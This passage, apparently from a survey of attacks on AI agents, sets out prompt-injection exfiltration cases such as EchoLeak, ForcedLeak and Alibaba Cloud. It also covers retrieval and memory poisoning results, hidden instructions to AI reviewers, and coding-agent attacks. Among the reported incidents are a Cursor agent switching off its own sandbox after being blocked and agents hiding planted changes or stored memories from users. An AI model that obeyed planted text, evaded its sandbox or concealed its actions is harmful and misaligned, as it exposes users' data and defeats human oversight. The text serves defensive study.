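This model revealed the access key almost every time, even though such a key is as sensitive as a password. Developers therefore cannot count on every model to show the reluctance that Alizadeh and colleagues observed. The test did favour the attacker, because the key was already in the context and the system prompt contained little except the format for calling functions. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models may be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but Rall and colleagues' mixed results for larger and smaller models do not support this as a general rule.

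Lan and colleagues' comparison of defences is more useful than the 88% figure. They ran each condition 30 times, with the planted instructions in the body of the page.

| Defence | Agent tried to send the data | Data arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 57% | 57% |
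| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |

When the software allowed requests only to a list of permitted domains, the model tried to send the key every time, but the software blocked each attempt. This defence doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so closing the outward channel makes more sense than relying on the model to refuse. However, Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker may still be able to send data through a permitted site if it has been compromised or forwards requests elsewhere.

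All of these agents were built for research, but Yang and colleagues tried to complete a leak on the real ChatGPT service. They used a fictitious birthday, which they assumed was among the details the chatbot remembers about its user, and asked the chatbot to summarise a page they had prepared. Their server log recorded the chatbot fetching the page and, five seconds later, making a request that contained the birthday. The private data was something the user had told the chatbot earlier, rather than the contents of a file or mailbox.

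The birthday leak shows that such a leak was possible on a deployed chatbot, but not how often it would succeed. Yang and colleagues measured a 72% success rate only for the first step, following a planted instruction, and on a later model than the one that leaked the birthday. The rate for the whole chain is probably lower. They also wrote the page for a request they already knew, and worked only in Korean.

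### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A flaw in a deployed product is "demonstrated" if researchers have shown that it works but there are no known victims, and "exploited" if someone has used it against real users. EchoLeak, the best-known leak of this kind, is a demonstrated flaw.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using its user's mail and documents. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot give away private data, and they reported the vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case. Copilot met all three conditions: it could read whatever its user could read, anyone could email the user, and the program that displayed Copilot's answers loaded images from the web.

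The attacker's email sits in the user's mailbox until the user asks Copilot a question about work and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot then follows the instructions planted in the email and writes an answer containing an image address with private data in it. When the user's program tries to load the image, it sends the data out. Press reports called this a "zero-click" attack because the user does not have to click on anything, but it works only if the user asks a question for which Copilot retrieves the attacker's email.

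Microsoft had a defence at each stage: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the program could load images. The researchers got past all three. The list failed because it included one of Microsoft's own services that would forward requests to other sites, a weakness Lan and colleagues warn about.

SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an attacker could have obtained the contents of internal files and messages, and that Microsoft classed the flaw as critical. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft said attackers did not get any sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration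 exposed users*, but outsiders have no easy way to check this.

EchoLeak shows that a major product was vulnerable to data theft through prompt injection, but not that anyone lost data. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind and write that someone had "weaponized" prompt injection to steal data from a production system, but their timeline records only the researchers' demonstration. The basic method was not new. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, describes it as an extended version of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products.

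Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Those options reduce Copilot's exposure to untrusted content, but it may then miss a relevant email from a customer or supplier.

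### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Three months later, Salesforce had a similar problem with Agentforce, its platform for building sales and marketing agents. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes the flaw, which the security company Noma discovered and named ForcedLeak. It involved companies' web forms for potential customers, such as one a conference visitor might fill in to ask for more information. Salesforce stores the answers with the company's other customer records, and an agent may later read them as part of its work.

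Planting instructions was very easy because the company had published the form for strangers to fill in. An attacker didn't need an account or an employee's email address. Once an agent processed the entry, it could follow the instructions, collect other customer records and send them out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the sensitive contents of the customer database were at risk.

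Noma, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), explains that the model could not distinguish the data in its context from instructions, that the agent's behaviour was too permissive, and that there was a way around the policy restricting which sites the agent could contact. The attack also used an expired internet domain, which the policy seems to have still trusted, so an attacker could have registered it and received the data there. If so, the list of permitted sites failed again, this time because nobody had kept it up to date.

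ForcedLeak is also a demonstrated flaw, since the reports describe what an attacker could have done and no victim is known. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September 2025 Salesforce had regained control of the domain and begun to block its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. The flaw became public on 25 September.

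These changes blocked the route by which data got out, but strangers can still submit the form, as they need to. Users were also advised to search their existing records for unusual entries, which is sensible because an instruction planted before the fix stays in the database. Such an entry should no longer be able to send data to an untrusted site, but it could still affect what an agent tells an employee.

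### Alibaba Cloud's requests for local data

In December 2026, planted instructions came from a company that the user had good reason to trust. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, has an official program that developers use to manage their servers by typing commands, and some of them let an AI agent run it. One developer found that ordinary queries had begun to return instructions for the agent instead of the information he wanted. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions asked the agent to send back information unrelated to the queries: the computer's login name and public internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and available tools.

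The developer supplied nothing and repeated the requests with a separate program. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, so tampering along the way was unlikely. According to IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, the instructions appeared only when a request contained the exact text the official program uses to identify itself. When he changed the version number in that text, the normal response came back. These tests come from one person's computer, and another user of the same forum could not reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud soon confirmed that it had sent the instructions.

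The company described the instructions as a security measure. It said that frequent requests from an AI agent had triggered its abuse-detection system, which blocked the requests and asked about the agent's environment to tell suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. The company said it would use the information only for security. This does not fully explain what happened, because the developer also got the instructions in reply to a single request. However, his earlier hour of heavy use may have left his account under suspicion.

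Alibaba Cloud's motive may have been legitimate, but the method was still prompt injection, because it tried to get private information from the agent without asking the user. The case also shows that "untrusted content" has to include replies from services the user has chosen and pays for. A valid certificate proves which company sent a reply, but not that an agent should follow instructions in it. Coding agents are especially exposed because they often have access to a developer's files and an unrestricted internet connection.

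Alibaba Cloud sent the instructions to a real user, which goes further than EchoLeak or ForcedLeak. There is no evidence that any agent complied, so this was an attempt to collect data rather than a known leak. The company has promised to use such countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. It has not said whether it received data from any other user's agent before then.

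## Misinformation: how manipulated sources become false answers

Suppose a competitor wants the office assistant to tell its user that the supplier's prices have doubled. He could send a message with a hidden instruction to report the higher prices, which works only if the model follows the instruction. He could also produce the same wrong answer by sending a convincing but false price list with no instruction in it, but only if the model treats the list as true.

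### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

A planted instruction can make an agent assert something false, promote a product or leave something out, as with the missing contract deadline in the public competition. Everything else the agent read in that mailbox could have been accurate.

In knowledge poisoning, the agent carries out its assigned task but relies on a false document, as with the altered delivery date. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who wants a system to answer "Tim Cook" when someone asks who runs OpenAI.

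Many defences against prompt injection scan fetched text for commands addressed to the model, but a false price list contains none. Zou and colleagues consider this an advantage for the attacker, because earlier studies had detected planted instructions very reliably. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a false document written to look like an update to older knowledge. A filter could hardly block everything that looks like an update, since people connect models to search engines largely to get updates. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that attackers write false documents to be relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that examines only the text relies on something the attacker controls. A defence can still use facts outside the attacker's control, such as who published the document and whether independent sources agree with it.

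Agents also give false answers when nobody is attacking them. A model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, and it may invent facts, called hallucinations, about later events or obscure subjects. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) says that models also hallucinate when the documents they retrieve don't contain enough to answer the question.

An agent can also repeat false information from a source that was not meant to deceive it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) recalls that Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because it had found an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The joke was presumably not meant to fool AI Overviews, which did not exist when it was posted. Poor sources are fairly common. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) classed 380 of 8,933 highly ranked search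 results (4.3%) as content farms or similarly unreliable sites.

| Cause of the false answer | Instruction in the source | False claim in the source | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Knowledge poisoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Honest but unreliable source | No | Yes | No |
| Hallucination | No | No | No |

To find the cause of a false answer, an investigator can remove the suspect text and ask the question again. If the agent gives the same false answer, the model probably invented it. Otherwise, the text was responsible, and the investigator still has to work out whether its author meant to mislead. The agent cannot easily tell either, because a lie and an honest mistake can have identical wording. Checking sources better should therefore help against both.

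### The two hurdles

A false document has to reach the model before it can do any harm, and the model then has to prefer it to whatever else it has read. For a question *Q* and a stored text *T*, the retriever computes a similarity score

s(Q, T) = Sim( f(Q), h(T) )

where *f* and *h* produce the numerical representations of the question and the text, and Sim measures how close they are. A false text clears the first hurdle if it is among the *k* highest-scoring texts, which the system passes to the model. Zou and colleagues call this the retrieval condition. Their generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when the false text is the only one in its context. The two can conflict. A text that merely repeated the question would score very highly but would not give the model an answer.

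PoisonedRAG was the first attack of this kind. Zou and colleagues planted five false texts for each target question in databases of millions of genuine ones, and the systems gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. On one set of questions the rate was 97%, even though the attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the model. The models tested included GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which are now old.

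The generation condition does not account for other passages that contradict the planted text. A text that produces the false answer by itself may fail when the model also receives those passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) says that PoisonedRAG works only when the false texts retrieved outnumber the correct ones. An attacker who plants five texts for each question can easily achieve this if the database has only one or two passages with the right answer.

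*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the competing passages matter. The system retrieved five texts per question and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the original database, it found only one passage with the correct answer for most questions. The researchers then added more such passages, first a moderate number and then a large number. The table gives the results for PoisonedRAG and for CorruptRAG, a later attack designed to make each planted text more effective. A retrieval score of 1, the maximum, means the system retrieved the planted texts perfectly.

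| | Original database | More correct passages | Many more correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG: success rate | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG: retrieval score | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| CorruptRAG: success rate | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG: retrieval score | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The extra passages made both attacks less successful, partly by pushing the planted texts out of the top five. But the system retrieved the two attacks' texts about equally well, so CorruptRAG's higher success must come mainly from how the model responds to the texts after retrieval. The wording of a false text therefore matters a good deal at that stage.

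These results suggest that obscure facts are easier to poison than well-documented ones. Thousands of pages name the head of OpenAI, but perhaps only two documents give the supplier's current prices, and the competitor may have written one of them.

Detection did little in these tests. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other changes to the system, lowered it to 5%. The system then answered 68% of the questions correctly, up from 27% without a defence. Zhang, Xin and colleagues still consider the combined defences only a partial remedy.

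Some newer systems compare the retrieved passages with each other and with the model's own knowledge, and try to resolve any conflict. According to *PURPOSE* (2026), the usual attacks are vulnerable to this because they flatly assert the false answer, which creates the contradiction these systems check for. The paper proposes an attack that avoids the flat assertion and reports that it works on five models. If so, checking for contradictions makes attacks harder but does not stop an attacker who plans for it.

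### Pages that agents already read

Researchers who test a private database can put the false text into it themselves. On the open web, an attacker has to get a page into the search results, which is difficult enough to support a large industry. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied an easier method, adding a sentence to a page that agents already retrieve.

Deep-research agents divide a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. One test of these agents used 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch restaurants and cancelling a Comcast subscription. In three open systems, 17 to 23% of the retrieved URLs belonged to sites where users write the content, most often Reddit. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for more than one question. An agent that makes dozens of searches may therefore still rely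 on a few pages that anyone can edit.

The attack was a simulation, so no false content went online. When an agent retrieved the most common editable page on a topic, the researchers' software added about 13 words in praise of an invented product or business. In one run, it added a single sentence about a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin to a Reddit page. The Co-STORM system then called the restaurant highly recommended, listed it among real ones and cited the page.

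The overall success rate is the product of the two hurdles:

P(mentioned) = P(retrieved) × P(mentioned, if retrieved)

For Co-STORM this was 60.6% × 50.6%, or about 31%. According to the detailed results, the abstract's range of 38 to 51% is the share of reports that name the invented product, counting only runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. The abstract describes it as the share that cite the planted text. The range was 30 to 53% when the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of short search results, with the planted text making up at most 4% of what they read.

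Success also depended on the topic. Once an agent had retrieved the page, it recommended a fake roadside-assistance company in 67 to 100% of reports but a fake cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov guess that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

The agents used GPT-4o-mini, and the attack might work less often on a stronger model. The researchers could not run the attack on commercial products without publishing the false text, so they only counted how often those products cited user-written pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. The two products may therefore differ greatly in how exposed they are, although citation counts miss pages that an agent reads without citing.

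### Why one document can be enough

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked mainly at the second hurdle. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. After quality checks there were 5,933 documents, none of which contained instructions. The researchers put some of these among the search results of two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent with three models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned or refuted it.

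When the researchers planted no documents, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion, so hallucination does not explain the results. With one planted document, 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion. Planting more documents made little difference, as the rate was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. The document's position in the search results also had little effect.

This seems to contradict the finding that PoisonedRAG needs a majority. The results probably differ because the tests used different kinds of falsehood. Many of the false conclusions in Zhu and colleagues' test concerned a method, event or result that does not exist. People rarely publish pages denying things they have never heard of, so there may have been little to contradict the planted document. A claim about an invented clinical trial is probably less likely to be contradicted than a false date for a famous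 one.

The success rate also depended on how a document was presented. Documents in the style of a research paper succeeded 61.0% of the time, blog posts 53.0%, news articles 44.0% and social media posts 37.5%. Attributing a document to a low-authority institution instead of a high-authority one lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. Every document was false, so the agents were responding to the appearance of authority. A human reader might do the same, but an attacker can create this appearance very easily.

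The timing of the planted document made the largest difference. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of its reports when the document arrived before the research began, 44.2% when it arrived during the research, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. Later searches apparently gave the agent some chance to replace the false claim with better information. Dong and colleagues also found that more searching helps. In their tests with several kinds of unreliable website, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers 49.9% of the time when it had to make three searches and 36.7% when it had to make nine. When it could decide how many searches to make, it usually stopped earlier.

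Zhu and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. They could not alter the product's search results, so they supplied the documents as local sources while it also searched the web. It may give more weight to documents that seem to come from the user than to web pages, so these rates may not apply to pages it finds itself.

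The models could often identify false documents when that was the task, but frequently did not check them when writing a report. Before the experiment, five models with access to search had checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classed as misleading. Three of those five models later ran the agents. Dong and colleagues saw the same gap between ability and behaviour in GPT-4.1-mini.

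Instructing the agent to check its sources lowered the failure rate in DeerFlow from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. The rate was 20–58% when a second agent checked the finished report instead, and 15–62% when both defences were used. For one model, the combination was worse than either defence alone, perhaps because the checking agent searched the same contaminated results and found the false document again.

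### Instructions hidden in social-web pages

Planted instructions are easier to defend against, as the benchmark OpenRAG-Soc illustrates. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built it from 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts. Some pages contained planted instructions, for example in image descriptions or in text that a browser does not display. Without defences, the models followed the instructions in 24.9% of queries.

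Removing hidden page elements lowered the rate to 13.1%. Also cleaning up unusual characters and requiring every sentence of the answer to cite its source lowered it to 4.7%. On 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forums, the three defences lowered the rate from 22.7% to 4.3%. When the researchers adapted the planted text, the defences lowered the rate from 28.9% to 5.4%.

These figures come from old open models and measure obedience rather than false answers. The defences would also do little against knowledge poisoning, since a false sentence in an ordinary forum post has no hidden elements to remove. Requiring citations might make the problem worse, because the agent would cite the forum post and the false claim would look well supported.

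Newer models seem to resist planted instructions better than they resist false claims. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, a simple planted instruction succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG. Dong and colleagues later added one unreliable website to real search results in 300 test cases. Planted instructions never succeeded against GPT-5 with a search tool, but the agent remained vulnerable to other kinds of unreliable content. Misinformation was the most serious of the five risks across all the models they tested.

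The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the change makes sense. A maker can train a model to ignore commands in web pages, because users rarely want it to obey them, but it can't train the model to ignore the claims there, because users want it to search for that information. If training against planted commands keeps improving, attackers who want to spread false answers will probably rely more on knowledge poisoning. Planted commands can still work, though, because attackers can reword them to get past the training.

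### Attempts to influence real users

Nobody was deceived in these experiments, but some companies have tried to influence the answers of real users' assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, each written to make an assistant favour the company in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

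The links were typically behind a button for summarising a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which included instructions to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored this in its persistent memory, the company could benefit in later conversations on other subjects.

This is neither clearly direct nor clearly indirect injection. The company wrote the instruction, but the assistant received it as the user's own message, so training a model to trust users more than web pages does not protect against it. Something similar happens when a user unknowingly pastes an instruction into a chat.

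The companies were real businesses, and Microsoft traced the practice to free tools whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Because these attempts targeted real users, they are stronger evidence of a threat than a laboratory demonstration, but they are weaker evidence of harm, since Microsoft didn't count how many people clicked on the prompts or how many answers changed as a result. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who signs a costly contract because of a button he clicked weeks earlier is hypothetical. The method's popularity is also little evidence that it works, because companies often buy marketing that doesn't.

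Some of the resulting answers might be slanted without being false. A company that asks to be remembered as a trusted source may deserve it, but the answer is still slanted if the assistant recommends the company because of the stored note rather than anything it found out about the company's products.

Knowledge poisoning may also be in use. After an early version of Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's paper became public, several online communities reported that people had been posting content to manipulate AI answers. One of them, a forum on medical supplements, changed its moderation rules. The researchers then simulated such an attack with 460 questions about supplements, and the agent recommended a nonexistent compound about 10% of the time. The simulation did not measure how many people received bad advice because of the real posts.

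In 2025, some authors hid instructions in their academic papers for any AI system that a reviewer might use. If a reviewer gives such a paper to a model and the model obeys, the editor receives a slanted review. The defence that the hidden text is a trap for reviewers who break a journal's rules on AI would not be very convincing when the text asks for a favourable verdict. Such a request benefits the author, and a trap only needs to leave a recognisable mark in the review, such as an odd phrase.

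### Was the user misled?

The success rates in these experiments measure how often an agent repeated a false claim or followed a planted instruction, not whether anyone believed the result. A user may already know the subject, notice an odd recommendation or never read that part of a long report.

A good test would randomly assign people to receive either a clean answer or a manipulated one, let them check the sources as they normally would, and then ask them to make a decision. The harm would be the difference

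P(wrong decision, given the manipulated answer) − P(wrong decision, given the clean answer)

The subtraction is necessary because some people would choose badly anyway. Asking people what they believe beforehand would also help, since someone who already trusted a bad product has not been misled into trusting it.

Dong and colleagues had a language model rate how helpful each answer would seem to a user. Among agents that could choose when to search, the average rating was 91.4 out of 100 with normal search results and 92.2 when the results included an unreliable site. If people judge answers in a similar way, they would see little sign that anything was wrong. This is weak evidence, because the rater was a model and a high helpfulness rating doesn't show that a user would believe the answer. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov cite earlier research in which people found the output of language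 models highly convincing even when it contained plain falsehoods. Some users would therefore be likely to believe a manipulated answer, but the research doesn't give a rate for the attacks described here.

Checking the citation may not protect the user either. In a real attack, someone who followed the link for the invented Mexican restaurant would find a Reddit comment recommending it. The user would need an independent source to catch the error, and people often ask an agent so that they don't have to look for one.

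The clearest sign that a false answer misled a user is that the user acted on it. Dong and colleagues describe a software developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. This is one person's own account, so it cannot show how often this happens.

### Honest guidance to AI summarisers

Some instructions to AI systems are harmless. For example, a museum might add a line to its website asking AI summarisers to mention that it closes on Mondays in winter. Neither the user nor the developer requested this instruction, but it is not an attack. A filter that removes all instructions from web pages would remove it too.

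Whether an instruction in a source causes misinformation depends on its effect on the answer. The line about the closing day does not, because including that day makes the answer more accurate and more useful to someone planning a visit. A toy manufacturer that asked summarisers to leave out a safety recall would be causing misinformation.

Many requests fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a hotel that has won an award asks summarisers to mention it. The award is relevant if the user asked about that hotel, but if the user asked for the best hotel in the city and the agent gave the award extra prominence because of the hotel's request, the answer is slanted. As with the disputed refund, it helps to consider what the source has authority over. The hotel is a good source on its own awards and breakfast times, but it has no authority to decide how it compares with its rivals.

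It also matters whether the owner would mind the user seeing the request. The museum could show its line to everyone and lose nothing, but the manufacturer's request would fail as soon as a parent read it. Concealment is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because web pages also contain a lot of harmless text that browsers do not display.

An agent can often avoid the problem by using the information in such a line without obeying the instruction. It can learn from the museum's page that the museum closes on Mondays, and mention this only if it is relevant to the user's request. An honest owner loses little, since plainly stating the winter opening hours would have worked just as well. The same rule works for a page that asks summarisers not to cite it because its information is out of date. The agent can treat this as a claim about the page, look for a newer version, and warn the user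 if it cannot find one.

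## Behaviour change: unwanted actions and lasting alterations

A false answer usually does harm only when the user acts on it, but an agent that can place orders or change files can do harm directly. After reading the supplier's message, the office assistant could take a single unwanted action and carry on with its work, or it could spend the rest of the task on a goal the supplier chose. It could also save something in its persistent memory or in a file of standing instructions, and so behave differently long after the message is gone.

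Single unwanted actions, replaced goals and saved alterations differ in how long the planted text influences the agent. With a single action, the influence ends with the function call, although the action's effects may be permanent. A replaced goal lasts until the session ends and the software discards the context. A saved alteration affects the agent in every session that loads it.

### A single unwanted action

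Suppose the assistant is allowed to place orders, and the supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to order 500 units at the new price. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant opens the message. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant places the order and then summarises the price list as usual. The order looks like any other, so the ordering system accepts it.

The assistant's permissions determine how much damage an injected message can do. If the assistant can only draft orders, the user can delete the odd draft. If it can spend up to £200 at a time, the loss could still far exceed £200 because the message could call for fifty orders, so the developer also needs to limit total spending. The damage also depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. A company can often cancel an order on the same day, but it may never recover a deleted file or a bank transfer.

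Browser agents have wide permissions because they work in the user's own browser, which is often logged in to their mail, calendar and shopping accounts. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration by Manifold Security against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension in the same browser could forge a click that started one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks, making it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This worked because the assistant did not check that a person had made the click. If the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, the assistant read them silently.

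This attack used a fake click instead of planted text, so it was not prompt injection, but it also produced an action the user did not want. The attacker would first have to get a malicious extension into the user's browser.

### Why coding agents are most exposed

A coding agent can do more than an ordering function because it can usually run commands on the developer's computer. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* points out that such agents act with the signed-in user's permissions. They can therefore delete files, read passwords and install software. They also read a lot of text by strangers, including bug reports, documentation and code, and routinely install strangers' software. In NVIDIA's tests, the coding tool Cursor blocked a direct command planted in a bug report, but it installed a malicious package from a proposed code change, and the attacker's code ran during the installation.

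Some evidence of this comes from real companies. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. They found 8,265 documentation files for AI agents, and on 120 sites these files named software packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and supplied harmless packages that contacted their server when run. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, a package on a Fortune 500 company's network contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more contacts followed.

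These files were wrong or out of date, and nobody had planted an instruction in them. But a criminal could have registered the same names. The researchers could not tell how many agents had read the documentation and installed nothing, so they could not calculate a success rate.

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published a more deliberate attack, which it called Friendly Fire. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) describes how Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, a widely used library for looking up map coordinates, and asked an agent to test the project's security. A note in the project's description recommended running a script as a routine check, and the script started the attacker's program. The researchers used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in modes where a classifier approves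 seemingly safe commands and stops only for risky ones. Both agents ran the program without asking the user.

The researchers wrote the planted files for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the attack also succeeded without changes against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Sometimes a newer model detected a mismatch between the program and its supposed source code but still ran the program. The researchers tested two products and four models but reported no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. The attack also requires a mode that users have to turn on, and Claude Code had stopped a cruder planted instruction to delete a project's code.

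### A goal replaced for the rest of the task

Suppose the user asks the assistant to compare offers from three suppliers and recommend one. The first supplier's message contains a hidden statement that the company has already chosen this supplier and only needs to complete the contract. If the model accepts this, it searches the user's files for contract terms, drafts polite refusals to the other two suppliers, and writes a recommendation for the first. Each step would be normal in some purchasing task, so a user who looked at only one of them might see nothing wrong.

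The new goal persists because the model generates each step from the whole context, which now contains the planted statement and the model's own earlier steps towards that goal. Those earlier steps probably make further steps in the same direction more likely. Removing one permission may not help much, because an assistant that cannot send the refusals can still slant the recommendation.

*Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an example attack that NVIDIA's security testers built for Codex. The testers wrote a small program in Go that used a malicious library. When the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment, it created an AGENTS.md file, which developers normally use to give coding agents standing instructions. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program's main function and to leave the delay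 out of the summary that human reviewers read. Codex treated the file as trusted, so it applied the instructions to whatever the developer had asked for.

OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk of using a malicious library, which can already run its own code. That is a reasonable point about the attacker's access, but the agent writes the delay into the company's own program, where it would remain after someone removed the library. NVIDIA reports one simulated scenario and gives no success rate.

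An agent may also work around obstacles to reach a planted goal. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test of Cursor by the firm Forever Security, in which a web page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking setup button. The user approved the command with one key, but Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, blocked it. The agent then switched off the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The command only opened a calculator, the attack did not work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026.

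### False notes in persistent memory

A lasting alteration could begin with an instruction in the supplier's message to save a note that the finance department has approved this supplier's invoices for automatic payment. The assistant writes the note to its persistent memory and gives the user a normal summary. The session ends, and the user deletes the message. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to deal with the month's invoices. The software loads the false note into the new context along with the user's real preferences, and the assistant pays the supplier without asking the user.

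One can write this as a pair of functions. In session *n*, let *m*ₙ be the stored notes, *u*ₙ the user's request and *x*ₙ the content the agent fetches. Then

action in session n = A( mₙ, uₙ, xₙ )

mₙ₊₁ = W( mₙ, uₙ, xₙ )

where A is how the agent acts and W is how it updates its notes. An attacker who controls *x*₁ can affect the action in session 5 through *m*₅, even if everything the agent fetches in session 5 is genuine. A filter that inspects only the newly fetched content would therefore find nothing.

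Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested this whole sequence. They wrote 108 cases, using 52 to train an attack generator called MemGhost and 56 to test it. In each case the agent checked an inbox on a real mail server, where the attacker's email sat among ordinary messages. The attacker could send only that one email and got no feedback. The attack succeeded only if the agent stored a false memory, showed no sign of this in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a later session as a result. One of the false memories was that the user's daily limit on Zelle, a payment service, had risen to $10,000.

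The tests covered foreground runs, in which a user asks the agent to check the mail, and background runs, which start on a schedule with nobody present.

| Model and type of run | Stored | Hidden from the user | Changed later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4, foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
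| Claude Sonnet 4.6, foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, foreground | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

In the background figures for Sonnet 4.6, the model stored the memory in 41 of the 56 cases and its reply showed no sign of the attempt in 41, with at least 40 cases in both groups. So in at least 14 of the 15 cases where it did not store the memory, its reply gave the user some sign of the attempt. MiniMax-M2.5 nearly always stored the memory but usually revealed this by accident, because it printed its intermediate reasoning in the reply. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect detection to become harder as models get better at working without revealing what they are doing.

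Simple attacks did much worse. None of the five handwritten attacks, which included a plain request to save the memory and say nothing, achieved all three aims on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. The models sometimes stored a false memory about computer security but did not act on it later, perhaps because of their safety training.

These results come from laboratory tests with invented users, and each test began with the email already in the inbox. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports a later test in which the researchers sent the emails between Gmail accounts they controlled. Spam filters caught some, but in more than half of the cases the agent still stored the memory without explicitly telling the user. The researchers have not yet published this test in full. The OpenClaw project, which makes the open-source personal agent they used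 most, objected that its guidance recommends sending untrusted mail to a separate agent with no memory or file tools. The paper did not test that arrangement.

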